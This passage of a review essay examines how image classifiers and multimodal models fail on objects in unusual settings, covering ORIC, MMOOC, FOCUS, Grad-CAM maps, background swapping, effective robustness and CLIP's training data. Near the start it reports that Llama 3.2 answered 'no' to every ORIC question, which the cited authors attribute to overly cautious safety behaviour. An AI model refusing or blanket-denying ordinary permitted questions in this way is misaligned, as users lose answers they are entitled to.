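| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8.3% | 44.9% |

The paper's entry for GPT-5 implies that the model invented 11.4%, but the model's overall recall and share of "yes" answers both imply 13.4%, so the entry is probably a misprint.

The two columns need to be read together, because a model can miss fewer objects by answering "yes" more often, but it will then tend to invent more. Grounding DINO missed the fewest objects and invented the most in this table. Llama 3.2 answered "no" to every question, so it invented nothing and missed every object. Li and colleagues attribute its answers to overly cautious safety behaviour. The three best models all leaned towards "no", so they were more likely to miss an unexpected object than to report an absent one.

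Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the surroundings with 50 questions from POPE, an older test that asks about objects that fit the scene. They kept the images and the correct answers but changed the object in each question, for example from a baseball bat to a vehicle that was also in the picture. Guessing would give 50% correct. GPT-5 fell from 100% to about 60%, and three other models fell from 96–98% to 56–60%.

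Visual difficulty could explain such a fall, although they argue that it can't because the images are identical. The object in question changes, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be much smaller or more hidden than the bat. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is also about 13 points.

Comparing results by object size is more informative. The table shows the percentage of objects in the images that each model recognised in POPE and in ORIC.

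| Model | Small: POPE | Small: ORIC | Large: POPE | Large: ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2% | 67.9% | 94.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% | 70.0% | 96.4% | 85.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% | 63.6% | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Emu3-Chat | 68.2% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 72.0% |

Even large objects are harder to recognise where they don't belong, by about 10 points for the three better models. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper that surroundings matter to multimodal models, though the objects in the two tests may differ in other ways, such as how much of them is hidden. It doesn't support Li and colleagues' further conclusion that incongruity matters more than size. Within ORIC, every model scores at least 15 points lower on small objects than on large ones. For every model except GPT-5, this drop is larger than the drop due to incongruity at any size.

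The choice of questions may also have disadvantaged particular models. GPT-5 picked the surprising objects, so the test concentrates on those that GPT-5 itself rates as unlikely. CLIP picked the plausible but absent objects, and LLaVA-1.6 processes images with CLIP's image encoder, which may partly explain why it reported so many objects that weren't there. Rankings that depend on a few points, such as Qwen3-VL's lead over GPT-5, are therefore not very informative.

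Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL further on 600 similar questions, rewarding correct answers. The rate of invented objects fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, but the rate of missed objects fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%. The model seems to have become less likely to report an object just because the scene suggests it, without getting much better at detecting objects that are out of place.

### Questions that assume something false

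ORIC's questions leave open whether the object exists. People often ask questions that assume it does ("What colour is the dog's collar?"), and a model may then invent details. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with over 41,000 pairs of images and questions. It uses "out of context" to mean that the image doesn't contain what is needed to answer the question, rather than that an object is in an unusual setting, such as a ship on grass. The model should decline to answer these questions, but it should answer those that contain something misleading and are still answerable.

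The category closest to invented objects is the "visual false premise", in which the question assumes an object, attribute or relation that the image doesn't show. The first column below gives some of the 18 models' scores on open-ended questions of this kind. Each score averages how often the model declined and how well it justified itself, as rated by three other language models, so it isn't an error rate. The second column covers questions that contain a false or irrelevant premise but can still be answered, and averages accuracy with a similar rating.

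| Model | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 76.8 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 61.5 |

The order is surprising, with a small open model near the top and two of the most capable models at the bottom. Zhu and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to decline to answer. That may be right, but some of these scores look more like an artefact. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.3 on answerable questions in yes/no form and 21.8 on open-ended ones. A problem with how it phrased its replies, or how the researchers processed them, seems more likely than a failure to understand the images in only one format. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent, scoring 14.3 or less on false premises in all three formats.

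How the questions were selected also complicates the comparison. Zhu and colleagues kept a generated question only if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed on whether it was answerable, and they also tested all three models. That should have favoured these models, yet o3 scored only 35.5 on yes/no questions with false premises. Presumably it had already labelled most of those questions unanswerable when asked directly. If so, a model can correctly label a question unanswerable when asked whether it has an answer, yet still answer it when given only the question.

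After fine-tuning on such questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score for justifying why it declined to answer rose from 43.0 to 49.5, but its score on MMStar, a test of general ability with images, fell from 65.1 to 61.4. MMOOC has no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 because they served only as judges.

### Comparing answers with labels

GPT-5's score of 71% on recognising unexpected objects isn't comparable to a classifier's accuracy on FOCUS. A classifier has to choose the right label from 1,000, whereas GPT-5 answered yes/no questions that already named the object, so guessing would be right half the time.

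This also makes losses look smaller. Suppose a model recognises 90% of objects in common settings and 70% in uncommon ones, and guesses "yes" or "no" at random when it doesn't recognise the object. It will answer "yes" for 95% of the first group and 85% of the second, so a 20-point loss in recognition appears as 10 points. Real models don't guess at random. A model that always answers "no" when it doesn't recognise the object would show the full 20-point loss, and one that always answers "yes" would show none. The 10-point losses for large objects in ORIC could therefore reflect a recognition loss about the same as ResNet-50's on FOCUS, or much smaller.

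The classifier's task is harder in one respect, because it must choose a single label, whereas a multimodal model can answer "yes" both to a stranded ship and to the beach around it. But the objects in ORIC are among the smaller ones in cluttered scenes, while many of those in FOCUS are the main subject of the photograph. This difference makes ORIC harder for reasons unrelated to the setting.

The two detectors in ORIC come closest to a fair comparison, because they were tested on the same images and objects as the multimodal models. Li and colleagues counted a detection as a "yes" if its confidence was at least 0.25. The average of the two error rates was 26.6% for Grounding DINO and 21.3% for GPT-5, a much smaller difference than in either column of the ORIC table. A classifier could be tested the same way, with a threshold on its score for each object.

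Conversely, one could show FOCUS's photographs to a multimodal model and ask which of the ten objects each contains, while restricting the classifiers to the labels that map to those ten. Both would then choose from the same list, and neither could be marked wrong for naming the setting, such as a beach, instead of the object. Because every FOCUS photograph contains one of the objects, this would still measure only misses and mix-ups. To catch invented objects, the test would also need photographs of the same settings without the object, such as an empty stable or a harbour with no ships, and "none of these" as an eleventh answer.

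## Why the errors occur and what retraining on such images shows

A classifier may recognise planes on runways but miss them on water for any of four reasons. It may rely on tarmac as evidence of a plane. The plane may be harder to see because it is small in the frame or spray hides part of it. The plane may be a seaplane, which fits neither of ImageNet's aeroplane labels. Or the photograph may show a boat wrongly labelled as a plane. All four could contribute to ResNet-50's location gap of 20 points on FOCUS. They need different remedies, since training on more varied backgrounds would help with the first but would not correct a wrong label.

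### What would separate the explanations

| Explanation | A test of it |
|---|---|
| The model relies on the background | Keep the object and swap the background |
| The object is hard to see | Keep the background and brighten, enlarge or uncover the object |
| The object is of an unusual type | Compare usual and unusual types in the same setting |
| The label is wrong | Have people recheck the photograph and the model's answer |

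Ideally a test changes one of these things and leaves the others alone, which is hard with photographs that someone else took. Cropping, as in the OOD-CV and ObjectNet studies, removes background but also enlarges the object. For planes, one could compare photographs of airliners and seaplanes, each on land and on water. If classifiers missed seaplanes as often on land as on water, the type of plane would be the problem. FOCUS has 296 photographs of planes on water, few enough for one person to sort by type in an afternoon.

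ImageNet itself provides some evidence on the competing explanations. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) used annotators' comparisons of ImageNet validation images with typical images of the same class to study the errors of 2,200 models. It divided each model's error rate on images with a given factor, such as unusual texture, by the model's overall error rate. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, this ratio was just over 2 for unusual texture, hidden objects and unusual subcategories such as a rare breed, so the model got about a third of those images wrong. Models did comparatively well on images that differed mainly in their background or were darker than usual. ImageNet's labelling errors followed the same pattern across factors as the best models' errors, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

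This shows that unusual types and hidden objects accompany many errors even in ordinary settings, and both are probably more frequent in FOCUS's uncommon photographs than in its common ones. It doesn't show that backgrounds are harmless. Annotators ticked "background" for about 80% of the validation images, so a background that differs from the typical images need not be uncommon.

### What Grad-CAM maps can show

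To support the background explanation, Kattakinda and Feizi present maps of the image regions that contributed to a prediction. They made these with a method that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 small grids of numbers, one for each filter, and each grid has 7 × 7 cells for an image of the usual size. For a chosen label, Grad-CAM calculates how much the label's score would change if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average of these changes over the grid is the filter's weight. The map is the weighted sum of all the grids, with negative values set to zero:

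$$L^{c} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^{c} A^{k}\right)$$

Here *A*ᵏ is the grid for filter *k*, and α is that filter's weight for label *c*. Suppose a filter for water has a weight of 2 for the label "seashore", and a filter for hulls has a weight of −1. If the water filter's response in a cell is 3 and the hull filter's is 1, the cell's value is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the responses are 0 and 4, the value is −4, which becomes zero. The map therefore shows evidence for "seashore" and leaves out evidence against it, including the ship.

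Kattakinda and Feizi show maps for three photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified and that a version retrained on FOCUS got right. The original network labeled the first, a scene in open water, "seashore", and the map highlighted the water. It labeled the second "dishwasher", apparently because of a bowl and some drawer handles. The third showed a cat in water, which the original network classified as a brown bear and the retrained one as a tabby cat.

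The wet cat classified as a brown bear is a poor example of reliance on the background. Kattakinda and Feizi write that the network used only "the wet, brown fur in water" and not the cat's head, but the fur is part of the cat. A soaked cat looks unlike most cats in ImageNet, so its appearance could explain the error at least as well as the water around it. One could test this by pasting the same wet cat onto a couch. If the network still classified it as a brown bear, the surrounding water would not be the cause.

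The other two maps fit the background explanation better, but three examples can't show how common such errors are. The researchers picked them from a test set of about 6,200 photographs, and only from those that the network got wrong before retraining and right afterwards. They also don't show maps for photographs that the original network got right. If those maps also highlight water around ships, highlighted water can't by itself explain why the network fails on other photographs.

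Comparing the maps before and after retraining is also misleading, because each map highlights the parts of the image that support the label that network chose. Even a single network's maps should highlight the sea for "seashore" and the cat for "tabby cat." A fairer comparison would use the correct label for both networks. This might show that the original network detected the cat but gave "brown bear" a slightly higher score.

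It is also uncertain how well such maps reflect what a network uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews earlier work in which some methods gave similar maps even after researchers altered the network's parameters or labels. In another experiment it describes, researchers removed the pixels that the maps ranked highest and retrained the network. Several methods were little better than a random ranking at finding important pixels.

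*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates Grad-CAM on a network that learned from images with a planted marker. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marker in every marked image, and on the same spot in 92% of images without the marker. The textbook treats this as a strength because the map reveals the shortcut even when the marker is absent, but it also means that a map can highlight a region that contains nothing relevant. A more direct check is to cover or replace the highlighted region and see whether the network's answer changes.

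### Swapping and removing backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues made such changes systematically in the 2020 experiments where random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models by 6 to 14 points. The table gives the results for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the team's nine broad categories.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine categories |
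|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the ImageNet version, cutting out the object and pasting it onto a suitable background lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and making the background unsuitable lowered it by only another 6.0. Without the suitable-background result in the second row, one might have blamed the background for the whole 20-point loss. The version trained on nine categories lost 14.3 points from unsuitable backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why this version relied more on backgrounds. Training with finer categories or more images made little difference.

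Two of their other figures are less alarming than they sound. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network predict the background's category, but they could try each object on up to 3,600 backgrounds from other categories, so this figure describes the worst case. They also report that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified it after they pasted the object onto a random background, so the 35% includes errors caused by the pasting.

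Retraining gives more direct evidence that the object alone is enough for most images. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so the background could not help it predict the label. This network was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on ordinary images. It was also 22.3 points more accurate when every background came from one particular wrong category, although its training had not included such a consistent mismatch. However, it was less accurate on unaltered photographs, where the background is usually a useful clue.

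The 2026 study by Bersch and colleagues examines the effects of pasting more thoroughly. It found accuracy losses of 9 to 19 points in 35 more recent models. Accuracy would have fallen if objects on unrelated backgrounds were smaller or closer to the edge, so Bersch and colleagues measured 18 such properties. None changed much as the backgrounds grew less related. They then adjusted for position and size, and for the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out object. This reduced the average loss from 14.5 points to 9.9, but accuracy still fell in all 35 models. They could not rule out that some objects match a scene better in lighting or perspective, but the results are good evidence that current classifiers, including CLIP, rely on backgrounds to some extent.

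Bersch and colleagues also examined where in a vision transformer the errors arise. The network divides an image into 196 patches, and they worked out which label each patch supported at every stage. In some failures, many patches supported the correct label but the final answer was still wrong. The correct label was nearly always among the top five in these cases, typically in second place. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-placed label raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers had tuned it on the same images. In most of the additional errors on unrelated backgrounds, however, hardly any patches supported the correct label, so the unfamiliar background seems to prevent the network from detecting the object at all.

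Pasted images may be a poor guide to how much of the accuracy gap in real photographs comes from the background. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) tested two recent models on CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs with common and rare backgrounds. On whole photographs, accuracy was 15.6 points lower with rare backgrounds for ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, and 9.5 points lower for SigLIP2, an image-text model. When software first cropped each photograph to the animal, the gaps were still 11.5 and 7.9 points.

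A box around an animal still contains some background, so background may cause some of the gap that remains after cropping. The reduction in the gap may also have causes other than removing background. On the rare backgrounds, cropping to the animal raised ConvNeXt V2's accuracy by 6.0 points, but cropping to the middle of the photograph raised it by 5.1, so much of the benefit may come from enlarging the animal. CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds were also chosen partly because CLIP had poor accuracy on them, which could have brought in photographs that are difficult for other reasons. The results are consistent with background reliance causing anything from a small part to most of the gap.

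### Retraining classifiers on FOCUS

Kattakinda and Feizi also retrained seven of their eight classifiers on FOCUS. They left out CLIP because it lacks the kind of final layer they wanted to adjust. They randomly assigned 70% of the photographs to training and the other 30% to testing. They went through the training photographs ten times and updated only the final layer, which converts the network's internal description of an image into scores for the labels.

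Every model improved on photographs with one or two uncommon attributes. The largest gains the paper quotes are for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, whose accuracy rose by 40 points with one uncommon attribute and 56 points with two. A gain of 56 points is far too large to be due to chance, even though only about 200 test photographs had two uncommon attributes. Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that retraining improves generalisation and lets the models identify objects in atypical contexts.

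Part of that conclusion is plausible. Since the earlier layers didn't change, the information needed to tell these objects apart must already have been in the network's internal description. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises and builds on research that agrees with this. Networks that rely on a shortcut often still encode the object itself, and retraining only the last layer on suitable examples can make them much more accurate where the shortcut fails.

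The test does not show whether the retrained models can cope with unfamiliar settings, because it contained none. FOCUS has 105 photographs of ships on grass. A random split puts about 74 of them in the training set and 31 in the test set, so after retraining, a ship on grass is no longer uncommon for the model. The test photographs also came from the same search engine and queries as the training photographs. If the set contains near-duplicates, some probably ended up on both sides of the split. This is an i.i.d. test, as described in the first section, and it would not reveal which cues the retrained model uses.

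The model could also improve by learning which labels are in use. Retraining could teach it to avoid the 774 ImageNet labels that are always wrong on FOCUS, such as "seashore" and "dishwasher". The correct label, such as one for a ship or a cat, might well have ranked next even before retraining. The model could also learn which label to use for deer, which make up 8% of FOCUS and have no exact ImageNet label, or that a seaplane counts as a plane. These changes would raise accuracy in uncommon settings without making the model rely less on the background.

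ViT-B/16 gained 56 points on photographs with two uncommon attributes, so it must have classified at most 44% of them correctly before retraining. It may have gained more on these photographs because it started from a lower score, so the larger gain doesn't show that retraining helped most in the strangest settings. For example, if accuracy had started at 55% with one uncommon attribute and 40% with two, gains of 40 and 56 points would have raised it to 95% and 96%, both near the maximum.

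A simple check would be to test the original model with the 774 irrelevant labels switched off. If that alone raised accuracy by 30 points, only the rest of the improvement could be attributed to retraining. It would also help to know how much accuracy rose on the photographs with nothing uncommon about them, since a similar rise there would suggest that the improvement came from labels or image style.

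Retraining might even add new shortcuts. Cats and dogs make up 78% of FOCUS's indoor photographs, so a model could learn to favour those two labels whenever a photograph shows a room. That would usually help on the test photographs, which have the same mixture, but it would make the model worse at recognising a bird indoors.

### Holding out whole settings

A better test would keep some settings out of the training data. MetaShift, one of the datasets that Yazdan Parast and colleagues use, works this way. The training photographs show cats on beds and sofas, and dogs on benches and bikes, so a model could learn to tell the animals apart by these objects alone. The test photographs show both animals with shelves, which the model could not have learned to associate with either animal.

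FOCUS would allow a similar test with more objects. One could remove all 1,697 photographs with snow on the ground, retrain on the rest, and test on the removed ones. Repeating this for each location would show whether training on some uncommon settings helps in others. Some photographs have several location labels, so one of a snowy street would have to count as snow and stay out of the training set.

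The test would need a second model for comparison, retrained on the same number of photographs, all of them ordinary. That model would also learn which labels are in use and adapt to Bing's photographs. If both models improved by 35 points on snow, the uncommon photographs would have contributed nothing. If the first model improved by 35 points and the second by 20, the 15-point difference would be reasonable evidence that the first had learned something that carries over to new settings.

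A harder version would leave single pairings, such as ships on grass, out of the training set while keeping other objects on grass. The model would then have learned to associate grass with deer and horses, so the background would be misleading. In either version, also testing on photographs from another source would show whether the gain depends on what Bing returns.

### Labelling the settings in ImageNet

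Kattakinda and Feizi also used the FOCUS labels to train three detectors, for time of day, weather and location. They used these to show that darkness and bad weather are scarce in ImageNet. Each detector was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer.

On 5,000 random ImageNet images, the detectors matched workers' labels for time of day in 74% of cases, weather in 71% and location in 75%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors recognise rare conditions. If workers had labelled 80% of the images as daytime, for example, a program that always answered "day" would have matched their labels more often than the time-of-day detector did.

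Kattakinda and Feizi chart the detectors' counts of dark and bad-weather scenes, but the workers' labels could have shown directly how scarce these scenes are. If 2% of the 5,000 labeled images showed night scenes, the margin of error would be only about 0.4 percentage points. That is much better than a count from detectors that disagree with people on a quarter of the images.

Even an accurate count of the training photographs in each setting would not explain the errors. A network that has seen few dark photographs may do badly at night because it relies on a familiar background, or because it never learned what a car looks like in poor light. Scarcity also doesn't predict the size of the gap very well. Darkness and bad weather are both scarce in ImageNet, but ResNet-50's gap is 9 points for time of day and 23 for weather. The weather gap may be larger because fog and falling snow cover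 the object itself.

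## Telling robustness apart from accuracy and from exposure to web images

A classifier that gets better at recognising ships in general will also recognise more ships on grass, even if it depends on the usual surroundings as much as before. Image-text models are harder still to judge, because they may have trained on web photographs of ships on grass, or even on the test photographs themselves.

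### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

An experiment that was meant to involve no shift clearly shows the link between scores on different tests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the collection of ImageNet's validation images as exactly as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and showed the candidates to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories.

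Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original images) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance can't explain this, since 10,000 photographs give a margin of error of about one point. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain it either. Researchers had been choosing their designs by their scores on the same validation images for nearly a decade, but if overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the old ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs are a little harder for classifiers, in ways they couldn't identify.

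Almost all of PNASNet's 28-point lead over AlexNet on the new photographs reflects general progress rather than greater robustness, because PNASNet also leads by 26 points on the original ones. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the drop in accuracy between the two sets shrank by less than two points.

The choice of photographs mattered a great deal. The researchers knew what share of the workers had accepted each candidate as an example of its category, and they built three versions of the test from the same pool.

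| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers accepting | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' acceptance rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers accepted | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. Matching the sets on acceptance rate didn't make them equally hard. Classifiers scored 11.8 points lower on the version with a 73% acceptance rate than on the original images, which had a slightly lower rate of 71%.

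This complicates results from search-built test sets such as FOCUS. If the photographs that passed checking were more clear-cut in common settings than in uncommon ones, or the reverse, that alone could change the accuracy gap between the two settings by several points.

### Measuring accuracy above the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new photographs against its accuracy on the original ones, the points lay very close to a straight line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such lines to separate robustness from accuracy. The line gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above the line:

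$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is model *f*'s accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β is the line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Taori and colleagues fit the line to ordinary ImageNet models after converting each accuracy *a* to the logit scale:

$$\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

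The fraction is the odds of a correct answer, so 80% accuracy becomes odds of 4 to 1 and 90% becomes 9 to 1. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a one-point gain near the top removes a much larger share of the remaining errors than one in the middle. The logit scale accounts for this by stretching the distance between high accuracies.

Suppose the fitted line halves the odds of a correct answer at every level of accuracy, although the slopes of real lines usually make the reduction vary. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its expected odds under shift are 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. At 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The table applies this invented line to two models that Taori and colleagues use as an illustration.

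| Model | Standard | Shifted | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 |

Model B is slightly more accurate under shift, but model A holds up far better than its standard accuracy would predict.

The generalisation gap does not adjust for standard accuracy. Two models that lie exactly on the line, with standard accuracies of 80% and 90%, have gaps of 13.3 and 8.2 points, although their effective robustness is the same. One could calculate effective robustness on FOCUS by using the photographs in common settings as the standard test and those in uncommon settings as the shifted test. But fitting the line would require dozens of ordinary classifiers, and Kattakinda and Feizi tested only eight.

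Remedies can also look less effective by this measure. In the OOD-CV tests, retraining ResNet-50 with AugMix raised its accuracy by 6.0 points in unusual weather and by 2.4 points on ordinary photographs. If the odds of a correct classification in unusual weather stay proportional to the odds on ordinary photographs, the 2.4-point improvement would account for about 4.2 of the 6.0 points, leaving 1.8 as a gain in effective robustness. In unusual contexts, accuracy rose by 3.9 points, and the same calculation leaves a gain of 0.7.

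Effective robustness can also make a bad remedy look good, because a model that becomes worse at everything may still end up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much a remedy changes a given model's shifted accuracy. One example is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny alterations calculated to fool it. In a test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models lay 6.7 points above the line on average, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the training had made them less accurate on that test.

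### How well the line holds

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The linear fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00, where 1 means that all points lie on the line) and nearly as good for ObjectNet (0.95). Eighty-six of the models used a technique intended to improve robustness, but these techniques achieved little or nothing on shifts between real photographs. The main exception was training on much more data, which helped only slightly and not always. A network trained on a billion Instagram images lay 1.5 percentage points above the ImageNetV2 line, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lay 0.2 points below it.

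Techniques did better on artificial shifts, such as noise, blur or simulated fog, but success on these was a poor predictor of robustness on real photographs. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A model that recognizes cars in photographs with digital snow added therefore may not recognize them in real snow.

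*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to over 3,000 trained models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. For 1,060 of the models, a line relating accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set to accuracy on a rebuilt version had an R² of 0.997. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

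A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the accuracy is

$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability (0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%). Undoing Φ puts accuracies on the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit scale. On that scale, accuracy on one test is a straight-line function of accuracy on any other. Suppose that a second test is harder by enough to lower every classifier by half a unit. A classifier at 84% then falls to 69%, and one at 98% falls to 93%.

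This model doesn't include backgrounds. Classifiers could fall along a line simply because fog makes objects harder to see, so a drop in accuracy along a well-fitting line isn't evidence of a shortcut. A classifier on the line may still rely on shortcuts, as long as the ordinary classifiers do so to the same degree.

Miller and colleagues offer another explanation, which also indicates when to expect exceptions. They consider a linear classifier that separates two classes of data points, each forming a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the clouds in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so that movement hardly affects it. What remains is

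$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

For example, with α/γ = 0.5, an accuracy of 98% becomes 84%, and 84% becomes 69%. The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. It fails if someone chooses the shift based on the classifier's mistakes, as when researchers filter a test set by a model's errors. It also fails if the classifier's training data contained information about the shift, which may happen when a model trains on web data.

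The line sometimes fits the data badly. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% standard accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance level, and 95%. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. It rose back to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, much as their theory predicts.

The exception closest to FOCUS involves camera traps, where networks are tested on images from cameras in new places. Networks trained only on the camera-trap images had an R² of 0.54. Networks that had first trained on ImageNet followed a separate line, with an R² of 0.88. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety of viewpoints may help at unfamiliar cameras. The "expected" accuracy in a new setting can therefore depend on which models one counts as ordinary.

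Models with better standard accuracy can even have worse accuracy under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative, and that shortcuts can contribute. I would therefore want to see the scatter plot for a new test before relying on a single effective robustness figure.

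### Why image-text models lie above the line

CLIP was the first clear outlier. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates which of them mattered.

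To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one network on these images and their text using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. Both networks followed roughly the same line on most of the shifted tests, far below the original CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

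In a second experiment they used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training does give extra robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it to classify using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average of shifted tests |
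|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then labels found by word matching | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second network had no language model and nearly matched CLIP on both measures. In other experiments, neither the wording of CLIP's captions nor its type of training objective added robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset gives the same effective robustness as training on all of it. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which images it trained on, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection.

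The experiments support this well at the scale they cover, but these networks trained on at most 15 million images, while CLIP trained on 400 million. The network trained on ImageNet images with Flickr text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, and a difference in robustness would be hard to see at such low accuracies. It is also unclear whether the images matter because of their variety in general or because the web collections happen to contain many images like those in the tests.

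CLIP may also lie above the line partly because of how the line is drawn. ImageNet models have an advantage on ImageNet's validation images because their training images came from the same source and were labeled by the same process. CLIP lacks this advantage, so its standard accuracy is low for its general ability, and it has less accuracy to lose on another test. Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without retraining them. These models lay on a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10 and lost less accuracy between the original test and the rebuilt one.

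In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues trained one CLIP model on about 200 million LAION images and another on the same images plus ImageNet's training set. The added images raised accuracy on ImageNet's validation images from 62.1% to 68.7%, but accuracy on ObjectNet went from 44.8% to 44.0%. By the usual calculation the second model is clearly less robust, because its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts a higher ObjectNet score, even though the two models recognise ObjectNet's objects about equally well.

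### Removing near-copies of the test images

That study mainly tested whether CLIP does well on shifted tests because it has already seen similar images. Results on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's categories, gave reason to suspect this. About 3.1% of its images have near-duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close match.

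Such a correlation doesn't prove much, because a common type of sketch may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed images from LAION and retrained. For each test image, they used an existing CLIP model to find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining collection was no closer to any test image than ImageNet is.

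They did this separately for each test and trained a new CLIP model each time.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A (images a ResNet-50 misclassified) | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

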